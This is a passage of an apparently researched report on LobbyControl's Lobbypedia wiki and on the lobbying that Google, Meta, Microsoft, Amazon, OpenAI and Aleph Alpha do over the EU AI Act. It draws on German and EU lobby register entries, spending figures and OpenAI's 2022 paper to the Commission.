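# Lobbypedia's profiles of AI companies and German technology associations

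## What Lobbypedia is and what its entries are built from

Lobbypedia is a German-language wiki about lobbying. It describes lobbyists, companies and associations, and their ties to politics. LobbyControl, a non-profit with offices in Cologne and Berlin, has published it since October 2010. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels research and campaign group and LobbyControl's partner in studies of technology lobbying, calls it a "wikipedia-like critical 'encyclopedia on lobbying'" in its *Research toolbox*.

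This report covers eight organisations for their role in AI policy: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, the German AI company Aleph Alpha, Bitkom (the association of Germany's digital industry) and the KI Bundesverband (the association of German AI companies). None of their Lobbypedia entries loaded on 6 December 2026, so the facts about each organisation come from LobbyControl's reports, the German and EU lobby registers and their underlying documents.

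### LobbyControl and its wiki

LobbyControl was founded in 2005. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024/2025* (2025), the founders wanted to oppose the lobbying power of corporations and associations, inform the public about lobbying agencies and think tanks, and bring about better laws. The group therefore does research and also takes sides. In June 2025 it went to Brussels with more than 116,000 signatures for breaking up Google, and it now employs a campaigner on the power of digital corporations.

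LobbyControl took in 2.24 million euros in 2025 and spent 2.36 million, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026). Just over 84 percent of the income came from private individuals, as membership fees and donations. Two foundations, the Schöpflin Stiftung and Olin gGmbH, supplied another tenth. LobbyControl takes no donations from companies, and no donor may contribute more than 10 percent of the annual budget. According to its *About Us* page, it also took no money from public institutions in 2024.

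The wiki went online on 28 October 2010 with portals on the finance lobby, the construction and property lobby, and people who had moved between public office and lobbying ("Seitenwechsler"). LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2010* (2011) mentions a new staff post for the project and a search for a committed group of outside authors, whom the staff would introduce to the medium. LobbyControl thought the early entries were most effective when the subject had published no biography and had no Wikipedia article, as with Helmut Bauer, who had gone from the banking supervisor BaFin to Deutsche Bank.

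Lobbypedia grew quickly at first. In 2012 it gained 203 articles and a portal on EU lobbying, and it won the Grimme Online Award, a German prize for online publishing, according to LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2012* (2013), which also thanks the outside helpers. The wiki added a "Lobby-ABC" in 2016, according to the *Jahresbericht 2016* (2017). In 2017 it added a searchable database of large party donations since 2000, with more than 10,000 entries. Staff compiled the database by hand, which the *Jahresbericht 2017* (2018) describes as painstaking work. One employee was in charge of the wiki in both 2016 and 2017.

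All this suggests that paid staff run the wiki and recruit outside contributors. It is harder to tell how firm the rules are, because the annual reports for 2010, 2012 and 2025/26 contain no sourcing rules or standard layout for entries. They also don't give the total number of articles. The only Lobbypedia statistic in the latest report is that the article on Katherina Reiche, Germany's economy minister and a former lobbyist for municipal utilities, had 27,069 views.

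### The records behind the entries

Anyone documenting a company's lobbying in Germany will probably start with the German lobby register, which has been mandatory since 2022 for those who lobby the Bundestag and the federal government. LobbyControl, which publishes Lobbypedia, had campaigned for the register since the association's early days. It submitted 8,700 signatures in 2009, but the Bundestag's petitions committee dropped the matter in December 2010. In 2017 LobbyControl and the website abgeordnetenwatch.de presented their own draft law. According to LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2020/21* (2021), the breakthrough came in 2020, when scandals around the politicians Philipp Amthor and Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg put the Christian Democrats under pressure to agree. LobbyControl thus helped create one of the main public sources on its wiki's subject, and it still lobbies to change the register.

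The equivalent for Brussels is the EU Transparency Register, in which organisations declare their lobbying budgets and staff. Researchers often use it through LobbyFacts, a website that LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory run together. LobbyFacts lets users filter and rank the official data but adds no figures of its own. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Researching corporate lobbying in the EU* notes that the site's archive goes back to 2012, so readers can follow a company's declarations over the years.

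Neither register covers everything. More than 1,500 European Commission staff have had to disclose their meetings with lobbyists since January 2025, but German ministries do not routinely publish such meetings, although LobbyControl is asking them to. Researchers therefore have to request documents under the freedom-of-information act or rely on journalists and leaks. LobbyControl, for example, investigated the Chinese company Huawei's lobbying over mobile networks with the broadcaster ZDF and FragDenStaat, a platform for freedom-of-information requests.

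### Reading a register entry

LobbyControl also has to register, and its entry, number R000176, is a useful example. The 4 July 2026 version, published in the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), covers the financial year from January to December 2025.

It puts spending on lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government at 410,001 to 420,000 euros, between 17 and 18 percent of everything the association spent that year. It names seven lobbyists but reports 2.82 full-time equivalents, a measure of working time in which two half-time lobbyists count as one. Counting names would therefore give about two and a half times the capacity LobbyControl reports.

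The funding section's bands for membership fees and gifts both match the accounts LobbyControl attached, *Vermögensübersicht zum 31. Dezember 2025* (2026). The band for membership fees is 1,100,001 to 1,110,000 euros, and the accounts show 1,102,476.65. The band for gifts is 1,020,001 to 1,030,000 euros, and the accounts show 791,167.82 in donations and 230,000 from foundations, a total of 1,021,167.82.

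The entry names the Schöpflin Stiftung as a donor, at 150,001 to 160,000 euros, but omits Olin gGmbH, which gave 70,000. Olin is missing because a donor appears only if the gift exceeds 10,000 euros and makes up more than 10 percent of all gifts. For LobbyControl, the second condition sets the threshold at roughly 102,000 euros. This threshold rises with the total, so an organisation that collected ten million euros in gifts could omit a donor who gave 900,000 without breaking the rules. LobbyControl's annual report does name Olin.

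The regulatory projects ("Regelungsvorhaben") come next. These are the laws or rules that a registrant reports trying to influence. LobbyControl lists eleven, each with a short description and, where applicable, the statutes concerned and the position papers sent, with recipients and dates. One project would double the maximum waiting period before former ministers take up lobbying jobs, from 18 to 36 months. In another, LobbyControl asks for firm enforcement of the EU's laws on online platforms, and readers can open the three-page paper it sent to members of the Bundestag on 3 March 2025. None of the eleven concerns the AI Act.

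This is the most useful part of an entry for research on companies, but it has a serious limit. The entry gives one spending figure for all eleven projects, so readers can't work out what LobbyControl spent on platform rules. They also can't work out from a company's entry what the company spent on the AI Act.

Registrants also revise their entries, so any figure from the register needs its date. The register keeps old versions online with their dates of validity. For example, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2022) for LobbyControl was valid from 2 November 2022 to 20 January 2023.

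### Why the totals do not add up

The sum of a company's German and EU figures is a poor measure of its lobbying budget. The two registers differ in whom the lobbyist approaches, and the same subject can appear in both. For example, LobbyControl's first project concerns a draft EU directive, but it belongs in the German register because LobbyControl wrote about it to members of the Bundestag and to the interior ministry. An organisation that works on one directive in both Berlin and Brussels has to estimate how to divide salaries between the two declarations, and the German entry does not show how it did so.

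The ranges differ as well. In LobbyControl's German entry they are 10,000 euros wide, even for sums above a million. Anyone adding up the ranges in the EU register must decide which point of each to use. For their 2025 study of the technology industry, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory produced a minimum estimate by taking the lowest value of each range, except in the bottom range of 0 to 10,000 euros, where they took 5,000, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*.

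It can also be unclear which year a figure covers, since each registrant reports on its own financial year. The two groups' 2026 study of all industries put total EU lobbying spending by companies and associations that declare at least one million euros a year at about 382 million euros. *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (The Brussels Times, 2026) assigns this total to 2025, while *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) assigns it to 2026 and adds that the two groups consider it an underestimate.

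Adding up figures can mislead even within the German register. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) for the KI Bundesverband notes that a wholly owned subsidiary with its own registration does part of the association's lobbying. A total that omits the subsidiary may understate the effort, while one that includes it may count some of the same work twice. Registrants also supply the figures themselves.

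### Register facts and LobbyControl's judgements

A campaign group, LobbyControl, decides which facts go into Lobbypedia, so an article may be accurate in every line and still be lopsided. LobbyControl collects signatures against Google while publishing a reference work on lobbying by companies such as Google. In its accounts by field of work, it lists Lobbypedia under "campaigns", together with research, publications, protest actions and guided tours. That category made up 58 percent of its spending in 2025.

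Bitkom (2023) made a related complaint about the register when the Bundestag reformed the register law in October 2023, objecting that the reform applied a double standard and presented lobbying one-sidedly. Bitkom was criticising the law, not Lobbypedia, but a slant in the register would carry over into anything that draws on it. LobbyControl also sees gaps in the register. It wants to narrow the exemptions for employers' associations, trade unions and churches, and to extend the law to contacts with officials below the head of a ministry division.

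LobbyControl's closest reply to concerns about partiality is that lobbying itself is imbalanced. In its analysis of the German register, 81 of the 100 largest lobbying organisations represented business and seven were non-governmental organisations, among them the charity Caritas and the German Red Cross. This is a fair reason to pay more attention to companies, but it does not address the concern about selection, because a wiki could still leave out facts in a company's favour. The donation rules do not address that concern either, because they guard against somebody buying the content.

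Readers can separate the documented parts of a claim from the inferred ones. For example, LobbyControl writes that the technology industry's EU lobbying budget of 151 million euros has consequences, because the Commission's proposals on data protection and AI match the industry's demands on many points. The budget figure is a sum of register declarations, and anyone who has the proposals and the demands can repeat the comparison. The claim that the money brought about the proposals is an inference, and nothing in either register could test it.

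The same annual report mixes these layers in its account of Germany's energy efficiency law. LobbyControl and the campaign organisation Campact compared a leaked draft of the law with lobbying papers on data centres. The report describes the result on one page as "striking parallels" ("auffällige Parallelen") and on another as proof that the ministry had adopted Big Tech's demands. Only the first wording describes the evidence. The ministry may well have adopted those demands, but parallels alone cannot prove it, because a ministry can reach the same position in another way.

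### The AI Act

All eight organisations lobbied on the AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, the final text is dated 13 June 2024, and it came into force that August, with its duties staggered over several years. Most of the lobbying concerned four subjects. The first was high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which were to meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight, for the most part from August 2026. The second was general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, whose providers have had separate duties since August 2025. A code of practice explains how to comply, and Table.Media reported that LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory had called in the EU Ombudswoman over it. The third was Germany's implementing law,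 which the cabinet adopted on 11 February 2026, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's Lobbyregister page *AI Act* (2026). Companies wanted little bureaucracy, uniform application across the member states and clarity about the supervisory authority. Aleph Alpha lists all three demands in the Lobbyregister under *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2026). The fourth was the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act and the data protection rules. It proposed, among other things, to postpone the high-risk duties. LobbyControl's annual report, which went to press in June 2026, still treats the Commission's plans for AI and data protection as proposals, and opposes them as a weakening of the rules.

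## Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each declare spending between 1.29 and 1.67 million euros a year on lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government. They register through German subsidiaries. The table uses their Lobbyregister entries from June to August 2026: *Google Germany GmbH* (2026), *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2026) and *Amazon Deutschland Services GmbH* (2026).

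| Company | Financial year | Spending in euros | Full-time equivalents | Named lobbyists | Euros per full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 1.29–1.30 million | 3.78 | 9 | about 340,000 |
| Meta | 2025 | 1.45–1.46 million | 1.55 | 8 | about 940,000 |
| Microsoft | July 2024–June 2025 | 1.66–1.67 million | 0.93 | 8 | about 1.8 million |
| Amazon | 2025 | 1.40–1.41 million | 2.12 | 13 | about 660,000 |

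The last column divides the lower end of each spending range by the number of full-time equivalents, and the results are strange. Microsoft's figure is twelve times LobbyControl's, which is about 145,000 euros, a plausible cost for one employee including office costs. Either Microsoft's spending includes much more than salaries, or the company counts working time very narrowly. Microsoft and Google both hold political events at their Berlin offices, which may explain part of the spending, but the entries don't break it down. Microsoft ranks first of the four by spending and last by staff, so ranking the companies on either measure alone would be misleading.

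Google declared spending of 3.00 to 3.01 million euros for 2021, according to the Lobbyregister's *Google Germany GmbH* (2022), and its figure has since fallen by 57 percent. Microsoft declared 3.0 million euros for July 2021 to June 2022, according to the Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2024), and its figure has since fallen by about 45 percent.

The Bundestag reformed the register law in the meantime, and the method of counting staff changed, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that both companies lost interest in Berlin. Google's 2022 entry gives a headcount of 31 to 40 employees, which isn't comparable with the later figure of 3.78 full-time equivalents. The method of counting costs may have changed too. Google's spending fell much more than its list of named lobbyists, which shrank from 13 to nine. Six of those nine were already on the list in 2022.

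Meta's trend is harder to establish. In 2023 a second Meta company had its own registration, employed no lobbyists and commissioned others to do its lobbying, according to the Lobbyregister (2023). Facebook Germany now states that it also represents its affiliated companies, so an older figure for Facebook Germany alone may cover less work than the current one.

The sums for Brussels are larger. Meta declared 9 to 9.99 million euros for 2023, with 41 lobbyists (18.45 full-time equivalents), according to LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*. Microsoft declared 7 to 7.99 million euros for July 2023 to June 2024, with 15 lobbyists (6.7 full-time equivalents), according to LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* (2024). Meta's sum is roughly six times its latest German figure and Microsoft's is roughly four times its own, although the years differ.

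Microsoft's declared EU spending has also grown, while its declared spending in Germany has fallen. Cann (2017), in *Google*, put both Google and Microsoft at 4.25 to 4.5 million euros a year in the EU, and Microsoft's later figure is at least 55 percent higher. A shift of effort towards the EU could explain the difference between the EU and German trends, but so could the change in German counting.

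### Google

Google lists 15 regulatory projects in the German register, many of which concern EU law. Lobbying in Berlin on EU law makes sense because the German government votes on it in the Council, alongside the other member states.

On the Digital Omnibus, Google wants the EU to simplify existing digital laws rather than add new ones, and to apply the same principle to the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. Between August 2025 and May 2026, Google sent German politicians and officials five papers on the Omnibus, totalling 66 pages. The longest, at 36 pages, went to the digital ministry on 16 August 2025, three months before the Commission published the Omnibus package. Two of the later papers went to the Chancellery and four ministries at once.

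Judging by its German projects, Google's main concern about general-purpose models is copyright. The EU's 2019 copyright directive opened the way for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of works, and allowed authors to refuse the use of their works for AI training. Google wants to keep this arrangement. It argues that the AI Act confirms the arrangement while adding transparency rules, and that legislators should not change it lightly. Its 29-page paper on the subject reached the digital ministry in April 2026.

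Google asks that Germany's law implementing the AI Act create a coherent supervisory structure, without fragmenting powers between the federal government and the states, and provide a suitable route of appeal through the courts.

Two further projects concern digital sovereignty, which roughly means depending less on foreign technology. Google wants the Bundestag to delete a reference to digital sovereignty from a draft law on public procurement. It also opposes the sovereignty criteria in the EU's planned law on cloud computing and AI, arguing that they would severely restrict what global providers can offer to public bodies, banks and energy companies. Google has an obvious commercial interest, but its warning could still be right, and customers who rely on those services would have reason to share it.

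Google is also the only one of the four that reports hiring outside firms to lobby in Germany. Its entry does not name them, so finding the names requires searching the entries of lobbying agencies, which declare their clients.

Records of conversations are harder to get. Cann counted 120 meetings between Google and the top level of the Commission from December 2014 to February 2017. Only the employers' federation BusinessEurope had more, with 140. The count left out contacts with lower-level officials and members of the European Parliament because nobody published them systematically. LobbyControl later asked the Commission for documents on a meeting between Google and Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, on 25 October 2023. According to *Lobby Control*, the group's page on the request platform AsktheEU.org, the Commission's reply of 6 February 2025 was only a partial success.

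### Meta

Meta asks for a pause in implementing the AI Act. It also wants a longer enforcement timetable and better coherence with EU copyright law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It says AI innovation in Europe would otherwise come to a halt. Meta sent a two-page paper with this request to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025, to members of the Bundestag four days later and to the economics ministry in June. Two more papers followed in February and March 2026.

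In a separate project on general-purpose models, Meta wants the Commission to revise and harmonise three documents that explain the duties of model providers: the code of practice, the guidelines on general-purpose AI and the transparency templates. It raised this with the economics ministry in September 2025, a month after the duties took effect. The documents are not part of the AI Act, so the Commission could change much of what providers have to do in practice without amending the law.

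Meta wants the Digital Omnibus to make targeted changes to the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the ePrivacy Directive, which covers the confidentiality of electronic communications. Its stated aims are clearer duties, less administration and more legal certainty. Its five papers total 82 pages, and the longest, at 44 pages, reached the digital ministry on 26 March 2026. Meta wants the German implementing law to be lean, add nothing to the EU's requirements and make the Federal Network Agency the regulator.

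### Microsoft

In its AI Act project, Microsoft mainly wants the law to divide responsibility sensibly among those who train a model, build a system on it and use that system, who are often different companies. It also asks for reasonable requirements for "foundation models" (an earlier term for what the AI Act calls general-purpose models), workable rules on watermarking AI output and clear definitions of what the law covers.

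This description still refers to the trilogue, the negotiations in which the EU institutions settled the text of the AI Act, although the final Act dates from June 2024. All nine papers attached to the project date from December 2024 to March 2026, so they are a better guide than the description to what Microsoft currently wants.

Microsoft also lobbies on international AI governance. It wants states to work together on global risks such as increasingly autonomous systems and AI that speeds up the development of chemical or biological weapons. A 99-page paper on this went to the Chancellery and the digital ministry in July 2024. Microsoft's position on cloud computing resembles Google's. Microsoft supports common technical certification in the EU but would leave non-technical "immunity requirements" to the member states.

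### Amazon

Amazon lists 30 projects, the most in the table, and only one is about the AI Act. Amazon wants the member states to apply the law as uniformly as possible, with a single point of contact for companies in each country. Ideally, it would like the same authority to enforce AI rules in other laws too. Amazon attached no paper to this project.

None of the 30 projects mentions the Digital Omnibus or includes a request about general-purpose models. The closest is Amazon's general request for less bureaucracy, which it lists under data protection and EU legislation, among other subjects.

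Amazon may still have a view on either. The subsidiary describes its business as the online store, devices such as the Echo speaker, and entertainment. It leaves out Amazon Web Services, the cloud division through which Amazon sells AI to other companies, so its 1.4 million euros may understate the whole group's lobbying spending in Germany. Amazon may also leave some subjects to its associations.

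### Two moves from the Bundestag

The register lists two people who recently moved from parliament to these companies. Moritz Gutbier ran the office of a member of the Bundestag until November 2025 and was on Google's list of lobbyists by 30 June 2026. Illya Trubman was a digital policy adviser to a member of the Bundestag until March 2025 and now lobbies for Meta. The entries omit the members' names and the dates the two men started their new jobs.

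Gutbier and Trubman were parliamentary staff, so the waiting period for former ministers did not apply to them. A former aide is valuable to a company because they know how an office works and whom to call. Trubman's old field is also the one Meta lobbies in. Nothing in the register suggests that either of them broke a rule or misused a contact. Microsoft and Amazon report no earlier public posts for any of their 21 named lobbyists.

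### Associations and think tanks

Companies can also lobby through other organisations that speak under their own names. An official who hears the same argument from a company, two associations and a think tank may take it for a broad consensus, even if the company helped fund the other three. The research organisation SOMO describes such a strategy in its "Big Tech Lobby Playbook" series. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Microsoft did not respond*, SOMO argues that the large technology companies coordinate worldwide and combine "narrative control and echo chambers" with direct lobbying.

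Part of this network appears in the German register, where Microsoft lists 50 memberships, Google 29, Amazon 23 and Meta 11. All four belong to Bitkom, the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany, the German startup association and the digital economy association BVDW. Each company also belongs to business associations close to the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens, where it can meet politicians from all three parties.

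Microsoft openly states that it helps write the position papers of the associations it belongs to and attends their political events to meet decision-makers. A Bitkom paper may therefore contain Microsoft's wording, although the other members, many of which have different interests, also have to accept it. Meta also coordinates with industry associations.

There is less evidence on think tanks. Google lists the German Marshall Fund of the United States, a transatlantic policy institute, and Amazon lists the friends' association of the Aspen Institute. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all belong to Atlantik-Brücke, a network for German-American relations. The entries omit the fees, so they cannot show how far any of these organisations depends on the companies. Membership also does not prove that a company influenced a particular publication.

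### The joint studies

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory have tried to measure lobbying across the whole industry. Their first joint study, *Die Lobbymacht von Big Tech* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, August 2021), counted 612 organisations that lobbied the EU on digital policy and put their combined spending at more than 97 million euros a year. The 2025 update raised the estimate to at least 151 million euros.

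That would be a rise of about 56 percent in four years. It measures growth only if both studies defined the industry and treated the ranges in the same way. Some of the increase could also come from organisations that registered for the first time. Still, the two groups' 2026 study of all industries also put technology companies first, with 73 million euros. The claim that this industry spends heavily in Brussels is well supported, and Microsoft's own declarations are consistent with it.

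The October 2026 study, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026, written with Bram Vranken), differs from the others in following one law through the Council. It begins with an unpublished email from March 2026, in which Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, asked to talk to a Danish official. Ruby had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals. Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, was leading a group of member states that wanted to undo the most contested changes.

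In October 2026, under the Irish presidency and with Germany's support, the Council changed course and approved a position that restored many of the Commission's proposals. According to Duffy, the new position further weakened the remaining safeguards in some places. Duffy finds many of the industry's central messages in the text and attributes the result to a massive lobbying campaign that Germany and Ireland supported.

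The email is good evidence that Meta followed the Council's work closely and tried to intervene. It is consistent with the German register, where Meta recorded three papers to the digital ministry on AI and the Digital Omnibus on 26 March 2026. But in the email, Meta only asks for a conversation, and it dates from a time when Meta was losing. The change of presidency could also explain what followed, since Ireland may have wanted looser rules anyway. German ministers may have wanted them too. The Council's position is not yet law, because the European Parliament still has to agree to the final text.

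### From request to legal text

In May 2025, Meta sent the German government a paper calling for a general pause in implementing the AI Act. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The timing and direction of this change are consistent with Meta's influence but don't establish it. Meta had asked for a broader pause and hadn't addressed its paper to the Commission. Other companies and governments may also have wanted a delay. Stronger evidence would be a sentence copied from a company's paper, a draft that changed after a meeting, or an official's note giving the reason for the change.

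The companies have said little in reply. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Microsoft to respond to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Article by article*, which accuses the large technology companies of shaping the EU's "roll-back of digital rights". Microsoft did not respond to that or to SOMO's series. This does not mean that it accepts the criticism. The reasons the companies give in the register come closest to a defence: simpler rules, legal certainty and room for innovation.

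Microsoft's entry also lists a project on GDPR enforcement, in which the company states that the regulation needs no major changes and asks instead for better guidance from the data protection authorities. This does not fit the charge well. Microsoft may have written the statement before the Digital Omnibus existed, but it was still in the register in August 2026, nine months after the Commission proposed to amend the data protection rules. Treating "Big Tech" as one lobby with one set of demands would obscure this position.

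## OpenAI and Aleph Alpha

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, declared spending 180,001 to 190,000 euros on lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government in 2025, about a seventh of Google's figure. Aleph Alpha, an AI developer in Heidelberg, declared 50,001 to 60,000 euros. Yet in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Aleph Alpha met the German chancellor and several members of the cabinet.

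The table shows data from both companies' entries in the German lobby register. OpenAI's figures come from Lobbyregister's *Sandro Gianella* (2024), *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2025) and *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026). Aleph Alpha's come from Lobbyregister's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2025), *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (20 January 2026) and *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (31 July 2026). The last column shows how many people were named on the date of the entry, which can be more than a year after the financial year ended.

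| Company | Financial year | Spending in euros | Full-time equivalents | Named lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | 1–10,000 | 0.10 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 10,001–20,000 | 0.20 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 180,001–190,000 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Aleph Alpha | 2023 | 30,001–40,000 | 0.35 | 5 |
| Aleph Alpha | 2024 | 30,001–40,000 | 0.35 | 4 |
| Aleph Alpha | 2025 | 50,001–60,000 | 0.50 | 5 |

### OpenAI in the German register

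OpenAI's registration dates from 12 April 2024. It was initially in the name of Sandro Gianella, then the company's head of policy and partnerships for Europe and the Middle East. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary later took over the register number.

Between 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's declared spending rose at least ninefold, but its lobbyists' working time rose by only a quarter, so salaries can hardly explain the increase. In the August 2026 entry OpenAI reports for the first time that it also pays others to lobby for it, and it lists memberships in Bitkom and GovTech Deutschland. Agency fees may therefore account for much of the increase, although the entry doesn't break down the spending or name an agency.

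GC Germany, the Berlin arm of the political consultancy Global Counsel, registered an AI Act project with OpenAI as the client on 2 October 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025). It contacted members of the Bundestag, their staff and ministry officials. OpenAI paid it between 1 and 50,000 euros for June to December 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *GC Germany GmbH* (2025).

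In December 2025 OpenAI still declared that it did all its lobbying itself, although the agency GC Germany listed OpenAI as a client before and after that date. OpenAI included one of the agency's consultants, Philipp Mühl, among its own four lobbyists and may have thought this was enough, but its entry did not show that an agency was involved.

Lobbyregister's *GC Germany GmbH* (2026) still listed the mandate on 16 January but had dropped it by 24 February. By then GC Germany had also lost four of its other five clients and no longer described itself as part of Global Counsel. It left the register in July.

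OpenAI has stated its aim on the AI Act in nearly the same way since 2024, as "innovative and competitive" AI regulation in Germany and Europe. GC Germany used almost the same words. Hardly anyone could object to this aim, and it is much less informative than Meta's request for a pause or Google's request for a particular treatment of copyright. OpenAI has attached no position paper that would make the aim more precise.

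On 5 August 2026 OpenAI added a second project, Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). OpenAI wants Germany to set up an AI safety institute and offers its experience from other countries. Such institutes, like the one in Britain, test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's experience could be useful, but a German institute would presumably test OpenAI's models too, so the government would need advice from people who have no product being tested. OpenAI doesn't specify the institute's powers, including whether it could demand access to a model or would have to ask.

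None of OpenAI's six current lobbyists reports an earlier public post. Two of GC Germany's consultants had worked for members of the Bundestag, but the agency assigned them to other clients. The job moves that journalists have reported are between companies. OpenAI hired lobbying and policy staff from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). Four of the six people on the German list joined it after December 2025, so OpenAI's spending for 2026 may well be higher again.

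### The paper OpenAI sent to the EU in 2022

Documents that the European Commission released under freedom-of-information rules provide better evidence of what OpenAI wanted from the AI Act. Perrigo (2023) published them in TIME magazine in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

The Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by their use. This works badly for a model that can rank job applicants, write poems and answer medical questions, because its developer can't know what customers will do with it. By 2022 legislators were discussing whether to classify all such general-purpose systems as high-risk.

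Three OpenAI employees raised their concern about this with Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system "by itself", but conceded that customers could put it to high-risk uses. It described its own precautions at length, including a ban on generating images of particular people, and called its approach "industry-leading".

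OpenAI also made more specific requests. It wanted to drop a draft amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work, and to rely instead on the duty to label AI output. It wanted providers to be able to update a system for safety reasons without a lengthy new assessment. It also wanted to exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a teacher to check.

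Much of this happened. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version without the amendment and without a high-risk label for all general-purpose systems. This version was Parliament's position for the negotiations with the member states, although Perrigo calls it the final text. The law of June 2024 also doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and it handles deceptively realistic output mainly through labelling. Article 6 exempts systems that only prepare a decision or don't materially influence it, unless they profile people.

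"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The result did largely match OpenAI's request, but that doesn't show that OpenAI caused it. Microsoft and Google had made the same argument, and they had far more lobbyists. The Commission, which drafted the law, was also a natural ally, because OpenAI was defending the Commission's own principle of regulating uses.

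Perrigo also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation at the time. In May 2023 Altman had asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful systems. Wanting licences for future systems is consistent with wanting few rules for GPT-3. Altman's call for regulation is harder to reconcile with his remark the same month, soon retracted, that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought the paper amounted to a request to trust OpenAI to regulate itself. He objected that the company boasted of its precautions but refused to have them made the legal minimum.

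OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the paper, that the draft law had "evolved substantially" since, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Answering a request for comments isn't improper, but OpenAI's reply doesn't address Leufer's objection.

OpenAI had seven registered meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament between January and mid-October 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Four took place in March, when Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed a high-risk label for systems that write complex texts without human oversight. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, recalled that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility". Parliament then replaced the high-risk label with a separate set of duties for "foundation models", an idea OpenAI told Perrigo it supported.

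### Aleph Alpha's register entries

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019. The company first registered as a lobbyist on 17 August 2023 and listed the AI Act, the government's AI strategy and start-up funding as its subjects. In Lobbyregister's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2023), it reported 51 to 60 lobbying staff but named only five. The reported range is almost certainly a mistake, since the company later declared 0.35 full-time equivalents for the same year.

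The entry was also out of date by the autumn of 2025. It still showed Aleph Alpha's spending for 2023, because the company did not complete its next annual update until that December.

Besides the German implementing law, Aleph Alpha now lists three other projects. It wants a reading of copyright law that is open to new technologies, and a practical, unbureaucratic application of the AI Act. The third project has the General Data Protection Regulation in its title, but its description repeats the one for the AI Act, so it doesn't explain what Aleph Alpha wants to change about data protection.

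The entries from March 2025 to July 2026 list no former public posts for any of the company's lobbyists. Andrulis was listed as a lobbyist in March 2025. By July 2026 he was no longer listed, but the two new chief executives, Ilhan Scheer and Reto Spörri, were.

### Aleph Alpha's access to the government

Between June and November 2023 Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which draws on LobbyControl's research. The company met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economics Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. In August the government invited Andrulis to its retreat at Meseberg, a country house near Berlin, where he met the whole cabinet.

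Aleph Alpha spent at most 40,000 euros on lobbying in Germany that year, less than a tenth of what LobbyControl declared for 2025. What the company offered politicians explains the meetings better than its spending does. ChatGPT had put AI in the news every day, and Aleph Alpha was the German company that could plausibly compete. In April 2023, two months before the first of the 12 meetings, an internal memo in the economics ministry had recommended that the ministry make itself "visible" in AI because of the wide media coverage. Ministers therefore had their own reasons for seeking out Andrulis.

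Aleph Alpha also had influential investors. On 6 November 2023 it announced more than 500 million dollars in funding from a group that included the retailer Schwarz, Bosch's venture arm, the software company SAP and the American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha Raises $500 Million for European OpenAI Rival* (2023). Several of these investors have long-standing political contacts, but whether they used them on its behalf is not documented.

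### The dispute over foundation models

Under Parliament's June 2023 position, providers of foundation models would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that the output came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament took this position into the trilogue with the Council and the Commission.

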